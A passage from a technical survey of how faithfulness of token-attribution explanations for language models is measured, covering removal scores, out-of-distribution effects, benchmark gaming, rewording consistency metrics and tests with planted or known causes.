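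The next table shows DeYoung and colleagues' AOPC results for a 2020 classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

| | Movie Reviews | FEVER | MultiRC | CoS-E | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
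| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.029 / 0.081 | 0.072 / 0.224 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores in every column. Attention is barely more comprehensive than random scoring on FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, and its sufficiency is worse than random on e-SNLI. Yet attention agrees with the human marks better than LIME does on Movie Reviews. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful.

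LIME's lead should be treated with some caution because LIME scores tokens by masking them, which is very nearly what the test does. LIME should therefore do well on the test whether or not the test measures faithfulness.

### Text unlike anything in training

After removal, the model has to classify fragments such as "superb moving". Inputs that do not resemble the training data are called out-of-distribution, and a model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary text.

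In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to how people interpret the score. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs that the data never covered, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers that training started from. Hooker and colleagues had raised a different objection, that when the probability falls, nobody can tell whether lost information or the strangeness of the text is responsible. Hase and colleagues consider this too weak because, for a given trained model, the change in tokens clearly caused the change in output.

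Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with the mask token. Every score then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. If that output happens to be 0.9 for "positive", masking "superb" would change almost nothing, while masking "dreadful" would reverse the prediction. Another training run might give 0.1 and make "dreadful" look unimportant, even though both models had learned the same things about both words.

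Longer texts raise the same difficulty less obviously. RoBERTa-base correctly classifies 70.6 percent of Wang and colleagues' English sentiment items without the human rationales. This shows that the remaining words contain evidence, but not that the model relied on it when it read the full review. Without a word like "superb", a classifier may rely on words it would otherwise have ignored. Wang and colleagues point out that the correct answer for the remaining text is neither positive nor negative, but the classifier has to choose one of the two.

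This makes comprehensiveness scores hard to interpret. For RoBERTa-base, removing the human rationales lowered the probability by 0.25 on average, and removing LIME's rationales lowered it by 0.57. LIME may have found words that mattered to the model and that people overlooked. But LIME also tried 5,000 masked copies of each input, so it may instead have found the deletions that most confuse the model, which would also produce a high score.

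Hase and colleagues also searched directly for the highest-scoring rationale for each input by repeatedly making small changes to many candidates in parallel. When every method was given the same amount of computation, this was the only one that consistently beat random search, which tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best. Established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients did not. The direct search improved on the runner-up by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. If the removal scores defined faithfulness, there would be little reason to use any method other than search.

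### Raising the scores without better explanations

A developer can also raise the scores by changing the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be done without changing the predictions or the explanations on ordinary inputs. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it.

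Their method relies on the fact that fragments are easy to recognize. They train a second BERT model to tell whether an input is an original text, a rationale by itself, or a text with its rationale removed, and which label the fragment belongs to. A wrapper around the classifier then acts on the result:

- For an original text, it passes on the classifier's normal output.
- For a rationale alone, it gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
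- For a text without its rationale, it gives that label a probability of 0.

In their example, a classifier is 70 percent confident that a review is positive and 40 percent confident after the rationale is removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper lowers the second confidence to zero, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest possible for that review.

On Movie Reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 on the original texts stayed at 92.4. Random rationales rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME reached with the unmodified classifier. Sufficiency had less room to improve, because the classifier was already 85.8 percent confident on average when it had only the rationales. It was still 77.7 percent confident without them.

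Building such a wrapper is dishonest and requires control over the model, so the trick threatens leaderboards where people submit a model together with its explanations more than comparisons of several methods on one fixed model. Even without cheating, two models can agree on every real text and every explanation and still get very different scores, because they behave differently on fragments that no user will ever enter. A model's confidence on the full text also limits how high its comprehensiveness score can be, which matters when comparing models.

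One proposed defence is to score rationales with a separate model. EVAL-X trains an evaluator on randomly masked texts, so that fragments resemble its training data, and measures how well it predicts the label from the rationale. Hsia and colleagues defeated this as well, using rationales that act as a code for the prediction. For example, an extractor could select a full stop whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The evaluator is meant to detect such codes, but two simple ones got the best possible scores. Hase and colleagues also object that a separate evaluator's scores may not reflect what the original model does.

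### Training the model on masked text

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on fragments as well as full texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps the same label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. The model learns to make the best guess that the visible tokens allow, so its output on a fragment reflects the data, at least largely, instead of the accidents of training. The extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. They also compared ways of removing a token, such as deleting it, masking it, setting its embedding to zero or hiding it from the attention mechanism. Some of these produced inputs less unfamiliar to the model than others, but the extra training helped much more than the choice of removal method.

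*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applied similar training to RoBERTa and found no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. A statistical test confirmed that masked inputs were in-distribution for the model. RoBERTa suits this method because its original training already consisted of filling in masked words, whereas ordinary decoders are trained on intact text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole of pretraining. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model trained to restore text in which a varying share of tokens is masked, so missing tokens are a normal part of its input. The paper separates two conditions for a faithful explanation. *Validity* requires that training covered the kind of change used in the test. *Agreement* requires that the explanation predict the effect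 of a change to within a stated tolerance. Masked training ensures only validity, because interactions between words, as in "not good", can still push the prediction outside that tolerance.

Masked training answers the objection about accidental behaviour, and it seems the best available reply for anyone who trains their own model. It doesn't stop someone from adding Hsia and colleagues' wrapper. It also can't help a researcher who has to explain a finished model, because further training produces a different model.

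### How much text each method leaves in

Researchers who test current decoders often use a softer kind of removal. In the version by Zhao and Shan (2024), each token stays with a probability equal to its saliency score $s_i$, which lies between 0 and 1; otherwise its embedding becomes zero. The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Write $\Delta_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ for the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ for the distance when they tend to go:

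$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

If blanking everything shifts the output by 0.8 and keeping the important tokens shifts it by 0.2, soft sufficiency is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.75. Higher is better for both scores, unlike in ERASER.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this test favors methods with high scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and integrated gradients kept 18, so random scores got a higher soft sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089).

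Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, so the test keeps 1.64 tokens on average. Setting α = ½ replaces each score with its square root, giving 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The test then keeps 2.4 of the four tokens on average, which meets a target of 0.6, and the order of the tokens doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

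With the correction, random scores have the lowest soft sufficiency of all nine methods, averaged over five datasets, on both Llama (0.427, compared with 0.505 for the best method) and Mistral-7B (0.365, compared with 0.467). On soft comprehensiveness, attention and two other methods still score slightly below random on Llama. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, scores highest at 0.919, but its lead comes from BoolQ, where the score can go far above 1 and reached 2.4. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, compared with 0.57 for attention and 0.50 for random scores.

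Most methods beat random scores only when the input kept more than about half of its information. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top tokens badly. If the ranking is the problem, these methods are weakest on the short rationales that people want to read. Zeroed embeddings may also still differ from natural text, so the correction makes comparisons between methods fairer but doesn't resolve the out-of-distribution objection.

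Another option is to remove whole sentences, since the prompt usually still reads as normal text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, give a chatbot only the prompt sentences that an explanation selected, or only the others. They then check whether the new answer still contains the content of a chosen sentence from the original answer. This doesn't require the model's probabilities, so it works for closed models. They define comprehensiveness as the share of content that remains without the selected sentences, so here a lower value is better. The input is more natural than with word removal, but the explanation is coarser and doesn't show which word in a sentence mattered.

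### Rewording the input

Removal scores need a predicted label, which rules out reading comprehension. Wang and colleagues wanted a test for all three of their tasks, so they reworded each input and compared a method's token rankings before and after. The test assumes that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg considered unsafe. Annotators made three kinds of change:

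- **Dispensable words:** they insert, delete or replace words that should not matter. "What are some reasons to travel alone" becomes "list some reasons to travel alone".
- **Important words:** they replace words that do matter with synonyms or related words. "I hate you" becomes "I dislike you".
- **Syntax:** they change the structure and keep the meaning, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

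Two people wrote the new versions for each task and two others checked them. As with the rationales, they judged by intuition which words the model did not need.

### Scoring consistency with MAP

Wang and colleagues measure consistency with a score they call mean average precision (MAP). Let $X^o$ and $X^p$ be the tokens of the original and the reworded ("perturbed") input, sorted from most to least important:

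$$\text{MAP}=\frac{1}{|X^p|}\sum_{i=1}^{|X^p|}\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}G\big(x^p_j,\,X^o_{1:i}\big)$$

$G$ is 1 if the token $x^p_j$ is among the top $i$ tokens of the original and 0 otherwise. For each $i$, starting from 1, the formula computes the fraction of the top $i$ tokens that the two lists have in common, then averages these fractions.

If four tokens rank A, B, C, D in the original and B, A, C, D in the reworded version, the top tokens differ, so the top-one overlap is 0. The top two, three and four tokens are the same sets, so the other overlaps are 1 and MAP is 0.75. If the order reverses to D, C, B, A, the overlaps are 0, 0, 2/3 and 1, and MAP is 0.42. This is the lowest possible score for four tokens, and it isn't closer to 0 because the full lists always contain the same tokens.

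A random order scores higher than a reversed one. With n tokens, the expected proportion of overlap between the top i tokens of the two lists is i/n, which averages to (n + 1)/(2n) over all i. This is 0.63 for four tokens and just over 0.5 for a long text, so a MAP of 50 percent on full lists indicates no consistency beyond chance.

Wang and colleagues' paper is not entirely clear about whether they compared full token lists or only rationales. They call $X^o$ and $X^p$ sorted lists of *rationale* tokens, which suggests that only the top k tokens count. If so, the chance level is (k + 1)/2n, or roughly half the rationale's share of the text. That is about 10 percent for English sentiment, 25 percent for similarity and 5 percent for reading comprehension. Integrated gradients on RoBERTa-large scored 40.6 on English sentiment, which would be worse than chance on full lists but about four times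 chance on rationales.

One published score suggests that MAP compares only part of each token list, not the full list. Integrated gradients on RoBERTa-large scored 18.0 percent on English reading comprehension. When two long lists contain the same tokens, the lowest possible full-list score is about 31 percent, which occurs when one list reverses the other. A full-list score could fall to 18 percent only if the rewordings replaced a large part of the text.

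*An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* defines MAP over all the tokens, but reports that one model's MAP rises as the extracted rationale gets longer. This can happen only if the token list used to compute MAP stops at the end of the rationale. The MAP expected by chance then also rises with length, which accounts for part of the increase.

### Scoring consistency with Pearson correlation

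The same benchmark adds a measure that compares the scores themselves instead of their order. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

$$\text{PCC}=\frac{\sum_i (v^o_i-\bar v^o)(v^p_i-\bar v^p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (v^o_i-\bar v^o)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (v^p_i-\bar v^p)^2}}$$

where $v^o_i$ and $v^p_i$ are the scores of token i before and after the rewording, and the bars mark averages. A token that occurs in only one version gets a score of 0 in the other. The measure leaves out changes of syntax, because there the tokens are hard to match up.

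A single dominant token can raise this correlation. Suppose four tokens score 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 before the change and 0.70, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 after it. The last three are now in reverse order, but the correlation is still 0.96 because the first token accounts for most of the variation, while MAP is 0.79. The reported correlations also cover only pairs of inputs with a statistically significant correlation (p < 0.05). This excludes many of the pairs in which the explanation changed most, so the averages are too high.

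The table gives the Chinese results for BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of ERNIE, a 2019 encoder from Baidu. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result among the four models.

| Category | MAP, attention | MAP, integrated gradients | PCC, attention | PCC, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.83–0.86 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.70–0.89 |
| Semantics | 0.80–0.84 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.69–0.89 |
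| Knowledge | 0.71–0.76 | 0.51–0.63 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Reasoning | 0.69–0.78 | 0.47–0.65 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.67–0.82 |
| Computation | 0.83–0.86 | 0.68–0.80 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.72–0.91 |

Attention is more consistent, as measured by MAP, for every model in every category. Changes in syntax reduce its consistency most. For RoBERTa-base, MAP in the semantics category was 0.88 when dispensable words changed and 0.70 when the syntax changed. But the syntax changes also reduced the share of correct answers in that category from 47.0 to 31.7 percent. If the model responds differently to the new sentence, a faithful explanation should change too, so the lower MAP is not evidence that attention is unfaithful.

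### Why a consistent explanation can be unfaithful

High consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method can achieve it without using the model. For example, if a method ranked the tokens of every text alphabetically, a rewording that changed one or two words would hardly affect the order, so MAP would be close to 1.

Something similar may have happened with attention in Wang and colleagues' LSTM for Chinese reading comprehension. Attention's MAP was 79.6, although its token-F1 was only 2.7, well below chance. The low plausibility alone proves nothing, but the way importance is calculated is another reason for doubt. The importance of a word in the passage is its average match with the words of the question, regardless of the model's answer, so the ranking could stay perfectly stable while the answer changed.

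MAP can also penalize a correct explanation. By Wang and colleagues' own criteria, replacing an important word should change the rationale. Suppose a method ranks the words of "I hate you" as hate, you, I, and those of "I dislike you" as dislike, you, I. It ranks the decisive word first both times, but "dislike" does not occur in the original sentence, so the overlaps for the top one, two and three words are 0, 1/2 and 2/3, and MAP is 0.39. A method that ranks the decisive word last in both sentences gets overlaps of 1, 1 and 2/3, and a MAP of 0.89. Matching each replaced word with its synonym before scoring would solve this, but the formula has no such step. Reporting results separately for the three kinds of rewording would at least reveal the effect.

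### Whether the two kinds of test agree

Wang and colleagues argue that MAP is a sound measure of faithfulness partly because it "has the same trend" as the removal scores across their three models with integrated gradients and LIME. Readers can check this claim against their English results, where Suf. and Com. stand for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Method and model | Sentiment: MAP | Suf. | Com. | Similarity: MAP | Suf. | Com. | Reading: MAP |
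|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, LSTM | 67.2 | −0.025 | 0.708 | 69.0 | 0.048 | 0.441 | 72.3 |
| Integrated gradients, RoBERTa-base | 64.1 | 0.059 | 0.392 | 65.3 | 0.153 | 0.478 | 66.9 |
| Integrated gradients, RoBERTa-large | 40.6 | 0.130 | 0.260 | 49.7 | 0.224 | 0.400 | 18.0 |
| Attention, LSTM | 67.8 | 0.123 | 0.298 | 76.0 | 0.221 | 0.313 | 88.3 |
| Attention, RoBERTa-base | 69.2 | 0.267 | 0.128 | 73.6 | 0.185 | 0.337 | 55.0 |
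| Attention, RoBERTa-large | 75.9 | 0.301 | 0.095 | 75.4 | 0.136 | 0.399 | 76.0 |
| LIME, LSTM | 63.2 | −0.040 | 0.762 | 60.0 | 0.134 | 0.311 | – |
| LIME, RoBERTa-base | 61.0 | 0.032 | 0.568 | 70.5 | 0.064 | 0.509 | – |
| LIME, RoBERTa-large | 62.9 | 0.053 | 0.505 | 71.8 | 0.019 | 0.524 | – |

The claim covers four combinations of task and method and holds fully in two: integrated gradients on sentiment and LIME on similarity. With LIME on sentiment, RoBERTa-large does better than RoBERTa-base on MAP but worse on both removal scores. With integrated gradients on similarity, the LSTM does better on MAP and sufficiency, but RoBERTa-base does better on comprehensiveness. On the Chinese data, all three scores agree in only one of the four combinations. A second is uncertain because the table lists identical removal scores for integrated gradients and attention on RoBERTa-large, which may be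 a copying error.

The comparison between methods matters more to anyone choosing one, and the tests conflict on it. On the two English classification tasks, attention has the highest MAP for all three models but never the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Of the nine combinations of model and method on sentiment, attention on RoBERTa-large is the most faithful according to MAP and the least faithful according to both removal scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the removal scores are inaccurate for attention. They also conclude that attention is more faithful than integrated gradients and call this consistent with ERASER, but DeYoung and colleagues found there that attention was less comprehensive than simple gradients. A ranking can be stable without any connection to the output, so the removal scores deserve more weight on this point, despite their faults.

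Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, likewise found that conclusions about faithfulness can vary substantially with the criterion. They propose two criteria to complement removal, drawing on research into adversarial attacks, which look for the smallest change to an input that makes a model fail. Sensitivity measures how little one has to disturb the embeddings of the supposedly important tokens before the prediction changes. If the tokens are important, a small disturbance should be enough. The input stays closer to normal text than it does after a deletion because no token disappears. Stability measures whether the explanation holds when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. An explanation that ranked tokens alphabetically would pass a test of stability but should do no better than chance on sensitivity,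 because disturbing arbitrary tokens has no special effect on the output.

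## Tests in which the right explanation is known in advance

Removal tests and rewording tests can give opposite results for the same saliency method, and resolving the conflict requires knowing which tokens the model used. Researchers can therefore choose or build data for which they know the cause of the output in advance, then check whether the explanation method finds it. The known answer can come from a grammar rule, a planted clue, the logic of a task, or pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Some researchers also build models with a known circuit, mainly to test accounts of a model's internal parts. Some known answers are less certain than others, because a model may not use what a grammar rule or a task suggests it should.

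### Grammatical cues

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) tested explanations of next-word predictions using the rules that an English verb agrees in number with its subject and a pronoun agrees in gender with the person it refers to. They sorted the nouns before a verb into cues, which have the same number as the correct verb, and attractors, which have the other number. For pronouns, they sorted the nouns by gender.

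One of their items begins "the consultant that loves the parents", so the next verb should be singular. "Consultant" is the cue and "parents" is the attractor. The test has four steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. Ding and Koehn replace the model's final layer with a small classifier that predicts only "singular" or "plural". Without this step, an explanation would mix several causes. After "At the polling station people", for example, the word "vote" depends on "people" for its number and on "polling station" for its meaning.
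2. The saliency method scores each noun. In the simplest version, the score is the gradient multiplied by the embedding, summed over all the numbers in the embedding. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and "consultant" has the embedding (0.5, 2) and the gradient (0.4, 0.1). Its score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. If "parents" has the embedding (1, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.2), its score is 0.1.
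3. The highest cue score is compared with the highest attractor score. If the model predicted "singular", the method passes, because 0.4 is more than 0.1. If the model wrongly predicted "plural", the same scores fail, because an attractor presumably caused the mistake.
4. The method's result is the percentage of items it passes.

Step 3 also works for wrong predictions, unlike a comparison with human rationales. This matters here because the transformer predicted the right number for only 59 percent of the items built like this one.

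The table gives the percentage of items passed. Random scores would pass about half the items. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 30 copies of the input, each with random noise added.

| | Verb number, news text | Verb number, template sentences | Pronoun gender, documents | Pronoun gender, template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient | 45.2 | 30.4 | 28.8 | 40.3 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 95.0 | 79.9 | 98.4 |
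| LSTM, integrated gradients | 81.6 | 88.8 | 58.5 | 88.1 |
| Transformer, gradient | 55.1 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 78.1 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 99.4 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 73.4 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 80.6 |

The plain gradient does worse than chance on the LSTM in all four datasets. Small changes to a model can also greatly affect a method's score. Ding and Koehn trained a three-layer QRNN, a relative of the LSTM, to imitate a four-layer one. On the template sentences for verb number, integrated gradients passed 79.7 percent of the items with the four-layer model and 98.1 percent with the three-layer model. Ding and Koehn therefore advise testing a method on the exact model to be explained.

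A pass does not show that the explanation is right, because the model may not use the words that grammar says are relevant. In "the consultant that loves the parents", the verb "loves" also shows that "consultant" is singular. A model could rely on the "-s" of "loves", but the test compares only nouns. Another item begins "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, and all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", which is not the subject. They still pass because any singular noun counts as a cue. Either the model was right for the wrong reason or all three methods were wrong, and the test cannot distinguish these cases.

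A model may not need a cue to choose a verb form. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied how an LSTM handles number and gender. *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) summarizes their result as showing that the model had a strong bias towards singular verbs and used them as a default. If a model predicts "is" unless something suggests a plural, a faithful explanation of "is" need not give any noun a high score.

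### Why one word and not another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, isolate the grammatical decision without changing the model, by explaining why it chose one word instead of another. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary saliency methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, "from". That word explains why a verb in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking". A contrastive method points to "dog" when the alternative to "barking" is "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

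The erasure version subtracts the effect on the alternative word from the effect on the predicted word. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the model's score for the next word $y$, and $x_{\neg i}$ the input with token $i$ blanked out:

$$S_i=\big[q(\text{is}\mid x)-q(\text{is}\mid x_{\neg i})\big]-\big[q(\text{are}\mid x)-q(\text{are}\mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

Suppose that in "The author near the senators", blanking "author" lowers the score of "is" by 1 and raises that of "are" by 0.5, while blanking "senators" lowers the two scores by 2 and 2.5 respectively. Ordinary erasure gives "author" 1 and "senators" 2, so "senators" looks more important. The contrastive scores are 1.5 for "author", which favours "is", and −0.5 for "senators", which favours "are".

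To check such explanations, Yin and Neubig took sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and wrote rules that automatically mark the deciding word. One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if its highest-ranked marked word is first in the ranking, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The table gives the averages for GPT-2 (2019), with the ordinary version of each method before the arrow and the contrastive version after it.

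| Example | Average distance to the deciding word | Random scores | Gradient × input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help *herself* | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.96 |
| A sketch of lights *doesn't* appear | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.43 → 0.50 |
| Phillip was lifting this *mouse* | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98 → 0.51 | 0.63 → 0.35 |
| Jeffrey *hasn't* criticized Donald | 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 → 0.89 | 0.72 → 0.84 |

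Contrast helps most when the deciding word is further from the prediction. In "this mouse", the deciding word comes right before the prediction, so a method that always chose the last word would get a perfect score without explaining anything. This makes the 0.98 for ordinary gradients weak evidence for them. In "Jeffrey hasn't", there is only one word to choose from, so even random scores reach 0.85.

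The rules can also mark the wrong word. In "Even these trucks have often slowed", replacing "often" with "ever" would be ungrammatical, and the rule marks "even" as the reason. But "ever" is wrong because the sentence lacks a word like "not" or "only" that would allow it, and a saliency method can't highlight a missing word. On these sentences, contrastive erasure scored 0.56 on the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, below the 0.63 for random scores, while ordinary erasure scored 0.96. It's hard to tell whether the method or the rule caused the low contrastive score.

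Yin and Neubig also had ten graduate students guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, a test that doesn't require a rule about which evidence is right. The students were right 61.4 percent of the time without an explanation, about 63 to 64 percent with ordinary explanations and about 65 to 66 percent with contrastive ones. The advantage of contrastive explanations over ordinary ones was statistically significant but small.

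### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can be surer of the cause if they put it there themselves. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to the training data of text classifiers and made those tokens decide the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one artificial token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if an additional token is also present.
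- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They took examples from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match, which made the dataset 20 percent larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so a model could not treat every text with an artificial token as a special case.

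A model trained on such data may not learn the shortcut, so Bastings and colleagues tested for this on new texts that all contained one. Models trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50 percent of the time, which is chance level. The rest of the text therefore did not help predict these labels. The results were very similar when the shortcut always contradicted the original label, which addresses the concern that ordinary words might have contributed when a review's sentiment matched the planted label.

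The main score is precision, the share of the method's top-ranked tokens that were planted. It counts the top one or two tokens, depending on the size of the shortcut. The table gives the lowest and highest precision on three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments. "Gradient length" is the length of each token's gradient vector, ignoring its direction.

| | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
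|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
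| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The simplest method works best for BERT but is usually the worst for the LSTM. LIME, which did best in ERASER's removal tests, finds single-token shortcuts almost perfectly but often misses part of a two-token shortcut. A good result on single tokens is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on harder cases.

Details of the calculation matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowers precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. The integrated gradients in the table start from a mask or unknown-word token. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for text, precision on BERT was the same as for gradient × input. On short film reviews with a single-token shortcut, this baseline lowered precision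 from 0.71 to 0.29.

The main weakness of these tests is that a planted shortcut may be easier to find than a natural cause. An artificial token that always determines the label is an unusually strong signal, while the evidence in a real review is spread over many words. Bastings and colleagues reply that natural shortcuts can be just as strong. Earlier researchers had found that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of the review. The two-token shortcuts imitate such ratings, in which "3" means little without the words that follow it.

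This is a good argument for using the test to judge how well methods find shortcuts, but not how well they explain predictions in general. A failure is more informative than a success, because if a method misses a token that fully determines the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence from the same model. The ranking of methods may also have changed since, because Bastings and colleagues tested only BERT and LSTM models, with one training run for each.

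### The sentence that contains the answer

A task can also supply the right explanation without artificial tokens. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) uses datasets of questions about short passages. The model has to decide only whether a passage answers the question, and a good explanation should single out the sentence with the answer. The target is the whole sentence because the answer alone doesn't show that the passage answers the question. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the words "The capital of France is" are stronger evidence of that than "Paris".

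The test covered only passages that the model had correctly judged to contain an answer. On Wikipedia passages, gradients picked the right sentence 91.1 percent of the time for a model based on ALBERT and 74.7 percent for one based on RoBERTa. LIME was right 69.9 and 58.0 percent of the time, and random choice about 25 percent. The comparison is unfair to LIME because it used only 100 altered copies of each passage, as its usual 5,000 would have taken too long. With 10 copies, it was right less than 40 percent of the time.

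Rychener and colleagues argue that the answer sentence must be the most important one, since without it the passage no longer answers the question. To test this, they first kept only the answer sentence, and RoBERTa's probability for "contains an answer" fell by 0.03 on average. When they instead removed that sentence, the probability fell by 0.62. The model's probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, so it must have kept its prediction for roughly 38 percent of the passages after the answer was removed, perhaps because they were still on the right topic. For those passages, the answer sentence was enough for the prediction but not necessary, and a faithful explanation could reasonably have chosen another sentence.

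The method also assumes that one sentence is enough to answer the question. The original dataset's creators say this is true of 86.4 percent of the questions.

### Texts that differ in one respect

All these tests look for words or sentences, but people often want to know about something broader, such as how much a restaurant's food affects the rating a model predicts. Many different words can express an opinion on food, so Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of concepts in *CEBaB*. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only the food, service, ambiance or noise changed, which gave 15,089 texts in total. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five people labelled each text, and in 99 percent of cases the majority agreed that the edit had made the intended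 change.

The effect of the change on a model $f$ is the difference between its outputs for the edited text $x'$ and the original $x$. An explanation method has to predict this effect without seeing the edited text, and its error is the distance between the two:

$$\text{effect}=f(x')-f(x),\qquad \text{error}=\text{dist}\big(\text{effect},\ \text{predicted effect}\big)$$

Suppose the edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.35 and raises that of "negative" from 0.20 to 0.65. The effect is (−0.45, 0.45). A method that predicts (−0.30, 0.30) gets the direction right but underestimates the size. Abraham and colleagues report one error for direction, one for size and one for both together. Here the direction error is 0 and the other two are both about 0.21.

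CEBaB compares six published methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food on a model's output for a review, the baseline finds another review with bad food and otherwise similar opinions, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two. For a BERT model that predicts one to five stars, no published method estimated the size of the effect better than this baseline, which had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.67 for random guesses. Only one method was slightly better at estimating the direction of the effect, and two were better when size and direction were scored together.

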